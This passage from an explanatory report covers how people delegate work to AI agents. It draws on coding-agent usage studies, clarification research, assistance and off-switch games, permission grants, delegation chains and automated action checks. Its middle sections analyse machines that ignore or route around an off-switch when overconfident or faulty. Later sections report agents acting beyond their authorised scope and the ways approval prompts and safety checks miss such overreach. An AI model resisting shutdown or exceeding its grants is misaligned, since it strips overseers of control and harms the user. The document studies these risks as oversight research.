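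The Scientist AI is probably the best reply to Yudkowsky's point about criteria. Its criterion is how well theories explain the data and how plausible they were beforehand. What the user does after reading the answer doesn't count, so frightening the patient or flattering the scientist wouldn't help the system meet that criterion. The system would be hard to engineer because no computer can weigh every possible theory. Developers would have to train a neural network to approximate the result, and the approximation could be confidently wrong about questions unlike those in its training.

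Bengio and his co-authors also expect others to keep building agents. They suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. But somebody could use Tallinn's loop here too, repeatedly asking the system which action would most probably lead to some outcome and carrying out each answer. The 2025 paper sets out a design and a research plan, so it cannot refute the claim of Gwern's that matters most to it, that agents learn better than systems of this kind.

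### Who decides in a coding session

Programming offers the best evidence so far of how much work people hand over to a capable agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions.

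To get these figures, Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session. The model sorted them into planning decisions, such as what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished, and execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. It then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude, which gave two percentages for every session. If a user asked for a login page and said what would count as finished, and Claude chose the language and wrote the code, the model would attribute the planning decisions to the user and the execution decisions to Claude.

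The percentages give every decision equal weight, so a choice that shapes the whole program may count no more than a minor one. They also depend on a model's classification of the transcripts. Anthropic says its classifiers agree with a stronger reference model on the majority of sessions, but the two could still disagree on many. The analysis covers only interactive sessions. People presumably make fewer of the decisions in runs where no person takes part, and those runs make up a substantial share of use.

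How far Claude went on its own varied with who made the decisions. Claude took about eight actions per instruction when users made more than 80 per cent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when it made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions.

Expertise mattered too, with each instruction from a novice typically leading to about five actions and each instruction from an expert to about 12. The model rated each user from novice to expert at the task, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. An accountant who had never used the programming language Python could still rate as an expert if she specified exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce and caught a case it got wrong.

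| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after the session ran into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

Verified success means the model judged the session successful and found firm evidence, such as passing tests. The comparison adjusts for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user seemed to work in software. It may still exaggerate the effect of expertise, because the ratings and the outcomes come from the same transcripts. If Claude misunderstood a competent user and the session went badly, she might have given vaguer directions as a result and looked like a novice.

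The link with expertise still makes sense: users who know what they want can specify the result and recognise a bad one, so they can hand over more of the execution. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate users, so people seem to need a working knowledge of the problem more than mastery of it.

### Longer runs and fewer approvals

People could keep most of the planning decisions and still supervise less and less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looked at how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. But the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

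The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models probably do not explain all of it. Anthropic suggests that users came to trust the product and tried more ambitious work with it. It concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Further delegation is therefore likely even without better models.

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval for all actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40 per cent. This looks like the gradual removal of review steps that Karnofsky imagined, except that each user decides when the evidence is good enough. Some of the difference may arise because people who distrust agents are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

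More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That reading is plausible, and it counts against the idea that experienced users stop paying attention. However, experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. An interruption comes after the agent has started, so it protects the user only if she notices the problem in time and can undo what the agent has already done.

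Data from companies that build their own products on Claude suggest that people supervise AI less on harder tasks. Anthropic's model classified 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks as having some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. It classified only 0.8 per cent of actions as irreversible, though it had no data on what happened outside the records it processed.

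Both studies use Anthropic's data on its own product, and Anthropic profits when people delegate more. They are still fairly clear evidence against Karnofsky's expectation that people would mostly run advanced AI as a tool, at least in programming, where users let an agent change files and run commands. They give less support to Gwern's stronger prediction that people will drop out of the process, since users in interactive sessions still make most of the planning decisions. Anthropic warns that software may be a special case because people can test it before they release it. People may be slower to delegate work when checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. The scientist also has reason to stay involved because each mistaken test uses up plates and six weeks in the humidity chamber.

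## Working out what the user intends

Users of coding agents still make most of the planning decisions, but they rarely write down everything those decisions imply, so the agent has to work out the rest. A user can help by writing fuller instructions or by answering the system's questions. The system can also infer her goal from what she does, or take only the steps she would approve of. All of these methods work better when the user already knows what she wants, but the materials scientist knows only roughly what she wants from an explanation of her long-lived plates.

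### Writing fuller instructions

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of requests that three junior researchers made to a research agent, a system that searches in many steps and then writes a cited report. When a report disappointed them, the researchers rewrote the request and tried again. In 176 of 203 pairs of first and final requests, the final one added information. In 45 per cent of these pairs, the first request lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or a population; in 37 per cent, it lacked a precise technical term; and in 33 per cent, it lacked a preference about the answer.

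Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks. They gave three agents both versions and scored every answer against the full question. Removing all three kinds of detail lowered the average score by 26 to 65 per cent, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Removing only the preferences lowered it much less. One question asked about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question left out the tonsillectomy, one agent wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

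The citations were about as accurate as before, so a user who checks them carefully may find nothing wrong with a report that answers a different question. The fall in scores probably exaggerates the harm, though, because an agent can answer the shortened question well and still lose marks for missing something only the full question asked for. The results still suggest that a user with limited patience should state the scope and technical terms first.

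The researchers in the logs often couldn't say what they had left out until they read a report that lacked it. The scientist can write "humid air, not salt spray" at the start, but she can't say how much of the accepted theory she is willing to give up, because she hasn't decided. A longer request that includes her guess may be worse than the short one, since the system will treat the guess as a requirement and discard explanations she might have liked.

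### Asking before acting

The system could ask her about the missing details, but the agents that Wen and colleagues tested seldom did so. With all three kinds of detail removed, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13 to 18 per cent of runs, and the two smaller agents asked in 2 per cent or fewer. The agents usually showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. Sometimes they stated an assumption and carried on, but these answers generally lost more marks than answers that showed no such sign, perhaps because the agents noticed only the largest gaps.

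Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, measured how much asking the user questions helps agents. They chose tasks that agents could complete, removed one or two details from each, and let the agents question a simulated user, a language model that knew the missing details and answered only questions about them. The table shows how often agents succeeded at least once in three attempts.

| Model and kind of task | Runs in which it asked | Success if it could not ask | Success if it could ask |
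|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, using software tools | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2, using software tools | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, using software tools | 50% | 44% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, repairing code | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, repairing code | 11% | 79% | 79% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded on all of the tool tasks when given full instructions, so asking for the missing details recovered 31 of the 53 points it lost when they were left out. Pu and colleagues chose half of the tool tasks because agents always failed them without the missing detail, so the gain would probably be smaller on ordinary requests.

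Each question also interrupts the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs when its instructions said the user was waiting to help, but 124 when they said the user was very busy. With the busy user, it still got about two-thirds of the benefit of asking, measured by how much of each task it completed. A system that asks selectively may therefore be more useful than one that asks about everything. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, adds that unnecessary questions can fill the system's context with irrelevant information.

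Training may explain why systems ask so few questions. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, point out that developers often reward a model for single replies that people rate highly, which discourages it from replying with a question. Telling a model to ask may not fix this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked vague questions that failed to recover the missing information. They propose training with two rewards. One depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, and the other on whether the model was right to ask. The first reward needs training examples with known answers, which are hard to obtain for open-ended tasks, and the second needs examples labelled ambiguous or clear.

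The simulated user in Pu and colleagues' experiment always knew the answer, but the scientist may not. If the system asks whether an explanation can assume an impurity that nobody has measured, she may have no view. She may choose an answer just to get on with the work, and the system will then record a preference she doesn't hold.

Showing her two rough explanations and asking which she would rather test might help more, because she can react to an example before she can state a rule. In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested a similar approach with 32 people who planned a trip or outlined a story. Their system, based on GPT-4o, led the work and asked the person for preferences, ideas and judgements. They report better results than with an ordinary assistant that waits for the user to lead. Such questions can help someone form a goal, but because the system chooses the questions,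 it also influences which goals they consider.

### A reward that only the person knows

People also reveal their goals by what they do. Suppose an assistant assigns equal probabilities to the scientist wanting to know why the plates lasted and wanting a cheaper coating. It estimates that someone who wants a cheaper coating would open the supplier's price list 80 per cent of the time, and someone who wants to know the cause would open it 20 per cent of the time. When she opens the list, the probability that she wants a cheaper coating rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

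*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors, turns this idea into a game between a person and a machine, now usually called an assistance game. It has these parts:

- a set of states that the world can be in, and a set of actions for each player
- a parameter, θ, that describes what the person wants and that only she can observe
- a probability distribution over the possible values of θ, which both players know at the start
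- a reward that depends on the state, both players' actions and θ, and that both players share

Both players try to maximise the expected total of this reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. The person therefore has a reason to show the machine what she wants, and the machine has a reason to learn it. The machine's reward depends on θ rather than on how she rates its work, so impressing her doesn't help it, whereas a system trained on ratings can gain from bad work that looks good.

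What the assistant learns depends on its model of how people behave. If the scientist opened the price list just to get the supplier's telephone number, the assistant has drawn the wrong conclusion. *Position* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic error. Several methods for learning from people's choices assume that people add up weighted factors, but when researchers interviewed people about their decisions, many described rules with thresholds. For example, someone might reject any explanation that requires more than one new assumption, however well it fits.

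The definition also assumes that θ is fixed and that the person knows it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a paper on these games, still says that the human knows the objective. While the scientist is exploring, she may look at prices, then at copper, then at old weather records. If an assistant treats each as evidence of a settled goal, it may become increasingly confident about a goal she does not have.

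### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to study when a machine would let a person stop it. The machine has a possible action but is unsure how much the person would value the result. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off. Switching off is worth 0 to both of them.

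Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2 on average. A perfect judge would allow the action only when it is good, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6. A judge who errs 20 per cent of the time allows 80 per cent of good actions and 20 per cent of bad ones, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20, or 3.2. The second row of the table shows the same calculation for a more confident machine.

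| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a judge who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.4 |

Deferring to a perfect judge is the best option in both rows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always judges correctly, the machine never loses by deferring, and it strictly gains if it assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. The machine needs no special rule about off switches, because it can infer from her decision to press the switch that the action was bad.

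With the fallible judge and these numbers, the machine defers when the probability that the action is good is 0.60 but not when it is 0.95. It stops deferring above about 0.89. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

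If the machine's 0.95 is accurate, she does better on average when it ignores the fallible judge, though she loses the power to stop it. If the true probability is 0.60, the machine still acts, and she loses 2 on average, whereas deferring would have gained her 3.2. In this game, the off switch is therefore least effective when the machine is overconfident, which is when she most needs it.

Designers could make the machine less certain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance between being too certain and being inefficient.

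Consulting the person also has a drawback. In the table, a perfect judge's answer is worth up to 6 points to the less confident machine but only 1 point to the more confident one. If each interruption subtracted 2 points, the more confident machine would not ask even a perfect judge. The forum post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes the opposite extreme, a hypothetical household robot that would be safe but practically useless because it checks whether it should switch off before it picks up each mug.

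### When the machine has the wrong model

The machine in the off-switch game is uncertain about the person's values, and it has the right amount of uncertainty. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asks what happens when a programming mistake makes the machine's model of those values wrong.

In his example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. She knows what the risky action is worth and tells the machine what to do. But one machine in ten has a sign error that turns the −50 into +54. Such a machine takes the risky action whatever she says, because even the lower of its two estimates is higher than the value of the safe action. Across all machines, she therefore loses 50 in 5 per cent of cases. That is an average loss of 2.5, which is more than she can gain from the other cases.

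Adding an off switch doesn't help if the machine can decide whether to obey it. The faulty machine infers that the user wants it to stop, but still calculates that continuing is better for her. Carey then considers a machine with a built-in rule that makes it stop when told. The user can order the safe action first and press the switch if the machine does something else. Nine machines in ten work and give her 1, and the faulty one gives her 0, so she gets 0.9 on average. But if the faulty machine can reach its goal by a route where the switch doesn't work, it takes that route and the user suffers the loss again.

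Rewarding the machine for stopping creates other problems. If the reward is large, even a machine that is working correctly will switch itself off and do nothing useful. Carey also tries a reward exactly equal to the machine's expected loss from stopping. This works if the machine loses a little by avoiding the switch, but fails if it gains even slightly.

One reply is that machines should sometimes disobey, because people make mistakes about their own interests. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate about whether such disobedience is desirable or a flaw. It could be desirable if the machine estimates the user's interests better than she does. Carey's example shows how badly disobedience turns out when the machine's estimate is worse, and neither the user nor the machine may be able to tell whose estimate is better.

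*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* replies more hopefully that machines in such games often fail cautiously. For example, in a game of 100 rounds, a machine proposes an action and the person tells it to switch off. The machine learns that the action was bad and doesn't carry it out, but it disobeys her by staying on because it might have a better proposal for the next round. Giving her a "wait" button as well as an off switch removes its reason to disobey. The argument is reasonable for a machine with a roughly accurate model, but it doesn't answer Carey's example, in which a faulty machine goes ahead with the harmful action.

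A commenter on the post argues that human error matters less than it seems if the machine has an exact model of how people err. A reply suggests keeping several models of the person, because no single model will be fully accurate. Carey had anticipated a similar idea and argued that the machine would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that nobody can compute with so many possibilities. He wanted a small, separate shutdown module that programmers could verify and that would work even if the rest of the system were wrong. He thought such a system could probably still be described as an assistance game.

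*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also separates obedience from the task. It proves that no single reward can satisfy all five standard conditions for accepting correction in every situation where the machine could switch off or tamper with its own reward. Its author, Aran Nayebi, therefore proposes five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the switch accessible, being truthful, causing few side effects, and only then doing the task. Such a system would stop when told, even if it were certain that it was right. Programmers would still have to implement the first objective correctly, so Carey's worry still applies, but to a smaller part of the system.

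### A building assistant in Minecraft

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in toy settings with about ten possible goals. The main experiment in *AssistanceZero* uses a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The person is building a particular house, and the assistant has to help without seeing the plan. The space holds 1,100 blocks of ten types, counting air, so there are more than 10^400 possible goals. Both players gain a point for each block they correctly place or remove and lose a point for each mistake.

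A standard training method barely worked. Early in training, the assistant usually placed blocks wrongly and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues did better by separating prediction from action. Their assistant uses a neural network to predict what the person will do next and which blocks will earn points. It then searches through possible sequences of moves, much as a chess program does, before choosing one.

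| Simulated person builds | Actions by the person | Share of the house finished | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 200 | 71% | – |
| With the best standard assistant | 191 | 74% | 7% |
| With AssistanceZero | 158 | 80% | 27% |

The simulated person therefore took 21 per cent fewer actions and finished more of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested AssistanceZero with real players, who took significantly fewer actions with its help and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. It also learned from corrections. Once, it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

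This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a huge number of goals. But every player had a specific house to build, and the assistant had trained on many other houses, so it could guess that four walls would probably need a roof. Nobody has a comparable collection of explanations for plates that outlast the theory, and no formula gives a point for each part of an explanation that is correct. If a player were still deciding between a house and a bridge, the assistant might well finish the house before she decided.

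### Acting as the user would approve

In 2014, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different design he called an approval-directed agent. The agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if she thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent instead predicts each action's results and chooses the action that best serves its goal.

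Suppose an explanation would fit a scientist's data much better without four odd readings. A system that aims for the best fit has a reason to drop them. An approval-directed system would predict that she would object, so it would leave them in, even if she had never thought to forbid dropping them. Likewise, if she tried to switch it off and would disapprove of being ignored, it would comply, however sure it was that its action was good.

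The agent acts on predicted approval, so it doesn't have to interrupt her before every action. But it has to predict her approval correctly, and a sign error in that prediction would be as harmful as the one in Carey's example. Searching thousands of possible actions for the one with the highest predicted rating would also favour actions the system overrates, just as a wide search favours overrated explanations.

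The agent is also limited by what the imagined overseer can understand. It will not run an excellent experiment if she wouldn't see the point of it even after long thought. Christiano suggested that she could have AI assistants to help her evaluate each action. This would raise the limit, but she would have to trust the assistants.

This method works fairly well at first when the goal is still forming. The scientist can approve of checking whether copper fits last year's data without knowing what kind of explanation she will finally accept. Later, relying on her approval may hold the search back, because testing an explanation that conflicts with her beliefs may seem like a waste of plates. She could also approve of twenty sensible steps in turn and end up with a project she would not have chosen.

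### Keeping the user's options open

Vivek Myers and co-authors proposed in 2024 that an assistant could help a person without estimating her goal, by increasing her empowerment, which measures how much her choices affect what happens later. When there is no randomness, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes she can bring about. If she can reach eight outcomes, she has 3 bits of empowerment, and if that number falls to two, she has 1 bit.

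A machine with an empowerment objective is designed to leave the person with the money, information and equipment that writers on AI risk fear it would otherwise acquire for itself. Myers and co-authors tested their method with simulated people in a grid world with obstacles and in a cooking game, where it did better than earlier methods of this kind.

For the scientist, this might mean photographing a surviving plate before anyone cuts it open, since a cut plate can't go back into the humidity chamber. It would also mean keeping the raw readings and avoiding irreversible steps. This is sensible help for someone who hasn't decided what she is looking for, but it gives her no guidance on where to look, and she eventually has to cut up a plate to learn anything from it. The measure also doesn't account for how much each option matters to her, so twenty slightly different coatings could count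 for more than the one test that would settle her question.

A later project by some of the same researchers applied the idea to programming. Their assistant writes code that is easy to predict from what the programmer has already written, and stops where the next part is hard to predict, because she probably has a decision to make there. This seems to divide the work well when the important decisions are also the unusual ones. But code for an average usually skips blank cells, so such an assistant might well write it without stopping, and the scientist would not notice that her average left out the intact plates.

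## Granting and limiting permission to act

An agent that has misread the scientist's intentions can do little harm if it cannot act on its mistake. Limits on what it may do work whether or not it has understood her, and she needs them once she lets the system order plates and run tests instead of only suggesting them. In 2026, AI laboratories reported that some of their own agents had acted outside their scope.

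*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines four terms. A user's authority is everything she may access or change, and a permission allows one specific operation. A grant passes part of her authority to an agent under stated conditions. An approval is her explicit confirmation of a sensitive action or of a wider grant. Having a tool is different from having permission to use it. The scientist's agent, for example, could be connected to the laboratory's ordering system but have permission only to look up prices.

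### From request to execution

Suppose the agent is testing whether copper protected the long-lived plates, and needs 20 new ones. The language model inside the agent can't buy anything. It writes a tool call, a structured request that names an operation (place an order), a target (the supplier's website) and details (20 plates, $300). Ordinary software around the model then handles the request:

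1. The software compares the request with fixed rules. Some actions always go ahead, such as reading a file, and others never do, such as deleting raw readings.
2. If no rule settles the matter, the software asks the scientist or passes the request to an automated check.
3. After approval, the software places the order, using login details that it keeps from the model.
4. It records the request, the grant that covered it, who or what approved it, and the result.
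5. The scientist can cancel the order until the supplier ships the plates.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar sequence for programming. Claude Code always lets the agent read and search files. In auto mode it also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because programmers usually keep a history of changes there and can undo them. Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to a second model, which decides in the user's place whether to allow them. This model checks each action quickly and cautiously, then takes longer to review any it has flagged. If it refuses, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer method. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user to decide.

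Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that it isn't enough to rely on an agent's own model to follow instructions about what it may do. Training a model to respect limits reduces unauthorised requests but doesn't rule them out. Developers also train agents on proxies, so an agent's judgement of what is worthwhile is a poor guide to what its user has authorised.

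Deciding where to put the outside check is harder. A check close to the model can take the whole task into account, but a program that the agent starts may reach the supplier by another route. A check on the supplier's website covers every route, but it can confirm only that a valid customer has ordered 20 plates. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in several places.

The record matters most when something goes wrong. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Strata and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which only 28 per cent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

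### A grant for one experiment

The principle of least privilege is that an agent should have only the permissions its task requires. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, name three ways to exceed a grant, which are using a permission that nobody gave, overspending a budget and carrying on after time has run out. A grant for the copper test could cover all three:

| Part of the task | What the agent may do | When the permission ends |
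|---|---|---|
| Study earlier results | Read last year's measurements | When it delivers its report |
| Analyse the data | Write files in one new folder | When it delivers its report |
| Get the plates | Place one order with the usual supplier, for up to 25 plates and $400 | After one order, or seven days |
| Start the test | Begin one 1,000-hour run on one shelf of the humidity chamber, once the scientist approves the settings | After one start, or 14 days |
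| Follow the test | Read the chamber's temperature and humidity log | When the run ends |

The agent may do nothing else, so it can't delete readings or email anyone. A login to the supplier's website would have been quicker to set up, but it would have let the agent buy anything on sale there. Even the narrow permission doesn't ensure good work, because the agent could spend $400 on the wrong steel.

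In the sample code in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), permissions that one agent hands to another expire after 900 seconds. That is plenty for reading a file, but a 1,000-hour test lasts 4,000 times as long. The table avoids this problem by separating permission to start the test from permission to read its log. The chamber runs by itself once it has started, so only the harmless permission to read the log has to last six weeks. Where possible, permissions should also end when the task does. An agent that delivered its report on day 20 but kept access until a fixed date would hold permissions it no longer needed.

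Suppose the scientist discovers on the tenth day that a technician had swapped the labels, so there is no anomaly to explain. She revokes the grant, and the software refuses the agent's next request. That may not stop everything the agent has started. Zhou and Zhang point out that a second agent can keep working after the first one's plan has changed, and that saved copies of data can remain after the right to read the original has ended. An order may also be waiting to go out. Revocation therefore needs to cancel pending orders and stop any helpers, and the scientist still has to decide what to do with the copies and the plates in the chamber. Surapani and colleagues found no standard method of revoking authority during a task.

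Permissions that are harmless on their own can also be harmful in combination. If the scientist later let the agent email the supplier, it could include her unpublished measurements in a reasonable question about steel. A rule that checks each action separately would allow the agent both to read the measurements and to send the email. Surapani and colleagues compared ten kinds of mechanism and found that each at most partly limited what an agent can learn or disclose by combining permitted actions.

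Least privilege is easiest to apply when the plan is clear, as it is for the copper test. In the wider search for an explanation, nobody knows which records will matter. If the answer is in the supplier's rinsing records and the grant leaves them out, the agent won't find it. The scientist could let the agent read widely but act narrowly, and have it request more permissions when it needs them. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, includes a procedure for such requests. But wide reading makes harmful combinations more likely, and each request interrupts the scientist.

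### Intelligent AI Delegation

An agent may pass part of its task to other agents, which the scientist may never have heard of. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes rules for such handovers. It treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as work. Under these rules, the two sides agree before the work starts on the recipient's role and limits, how it will report progress, what evidence will show that it has finished, and what happens if it fails. The agreement also protects the recipient, for instance with compensation if the delegator cancels.

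Tomašev and colleagues want the amount of checking to depend on the task. An agent could have standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo. For high-stakes work, it would receive each permission only when needed and only for the length of the task, with a person's approval where appropriate. The system could automatically give work to another agent if a reversible step failed, but it would have to stop or call a person if the failed step was irreversible and critical.

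Tomašev and colleagues also propose "contract-first decomposition", which means delegating a task only if someone can check the result precisely. If a result would be too subjective, costly or complex to check, the system divides the task further. "Explain the plates" might become "measure the copper on each plate" and "predict which of last year's plates should have lasted longer". Both results can be checked, but the checks don't show that together they make a good explanation. Dividing the question sensibly also requires some idea of the answer, since measuring copper makes sense only if copper is already a suspected cause. Tomašev and colleagues give open-ended research as an example of work that is hard to verify and needs either a highly trusted recipient or expensive oversight, so this part of their framework helps least with the scientist's fourth request.

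In a chain of delegation, each agent may pass on only the permissions that the next part of the work requires. One suggested tool is a digital token that lets its holder read one folder and do nothing else. Each later holder can add restrictions but can't remove any. The sample code in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses a simpler rule, which grants the recipient every right it requests that the giver holds. This keeps authority from growing along the chain, but it falls short of least privilege. For example, the agent that analyses the data could get the right to order plates just by requesting it, if the main agent held that right. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes further options, such as capping the length of the chain or requiring several approvals.

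Checking follows the same chain. If the scientist's agent A hires B, and B hires C, then B checks C's work and signs a report on it. A checks B's work and whether B checked C properly. If C's mistake harms A, A holds B responsible, and B in turn holds C responsible. The scientist does not have to inspect agents three steps away, but the risk of losing her restrictions can grow with each handover. If each handover had an independent 95 per cent chance of preserving them, five handovers would preserve them only 77 per cent of the time.

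To keep responsibility from getting lost in a long chain, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the person for fresh authority. The value of the first option depends on how much money backs it, since a program can't pay for ruined plates itself. Tomašev and colleagues suggest deposits and insurance, but a company or person would still have to fund them.

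The paper reports no experiments. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that make payments, turns some of the paper's ideas into eight fixed checks and a queue for human review, and describes how to evaluate them. Surapani and colleagues look more broadly at which mechanisms people already use. Two of the researchers rated the evidence in 89 sources, and some of their ratings appear below.

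| Mechanism | What it would do for the scientist | Strongest evidence found |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Keep the agent's programs away from her other files and the network | Production use |
| Expiring access token | Let the agent into one service for a limited time | Production use |
| Tracking where information came from and where it may go | Keep unpublished measurements out of emails | Prototypes with systematic tests |
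| Tokens that carry identity and narrower authority from agent to agent | Keep her limits in force along a chain | Concepts and early prototypes |

Some tokens that later holders can restrict but not expand are already used in production, so Tomašev and colleagues can build on existing technology. Getting different companies' agents to carry a person's limits all the way down a chain is still untested. Surapani and colleagues examined Amazon Bedrock Agents, a commercial platform, and found that an agent calls another using permissions attached to the calling agent's role, rather than passing on a narrower share of what the user delegated.

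### How people use approval prompts

The system can ask the user about anything the fixed rules don't cover, but this works badly if she has to answer too often. People who receive many requests may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of prompts about single actions but rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval.

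Most of the actions were probably safe, so the 97 per cent figure doesn't prove carelessness. Nor does a rejected plan show that someone spotted a danger, since people also reject plans because they have changed their minds or prefer another method. Still, the large difference is consistent with people thinking harder about a plan than about the fortieth command of the day. It also fits with users of coding agents making most of the planning decisions and leaving most of the execution to the agent. Many users had stopped answering prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

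Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom it hired through a research company. They worked on coding tasks and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, whatever the tester chose. Testers stopped the command 13.6 per cent of the time, and the automated check in auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic's counts give this breakdown:

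| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Requiring both approvals would therefore have stopped only six more commands than the check alone, and 110 would still have got through. The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a likely reason for the decline, but it can't explain why testers approved five in six dangerous commands at the start.

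The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a bad command could not harm their own work. Developers who are protecting their own work may read prompts more carefully. But developers may also have become less careful after seeing thousands of prompts over months, and people usually take more care when they know they are being watched. It is hard to say which effects are stronger. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, as it was with its usage data.

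Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, though they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and the two groups of users may have been doing different work. The percentages also don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary sessions, because the sample contained only flagged ones.

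### Trusting the automated check

The check's false alarms also matter, because a check that blocked everything would have stopped every dangerous command in the experiment. In Anthropic's earlier tests on 10,000 real actions by its staff's agents, the check blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would wrongly block about four of every 1,000 harmless actions, which is tolerable if the agent can usually find another way.

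The same tests included 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to go further than its user had authorised. The check missed 17 per cent of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, if the scientist told her agent to "clear out the old files", a check might accept that as permission to delete last year's readings. The check, like the agent, has to work out what the user intends.

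Anthropic designed the check to receive the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations couldn't lead it to a bad decision. However, the check in those tests was also a Claude model, so it may share some of the agent's blind spots. Users can't easily tell whether it does, because they would need a record of dangerous actions that both models missed.

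In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its main individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to working systems. Its engineers had written earlier that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. The experiment suggests that few people are that careful, at least with prompts of this kind.

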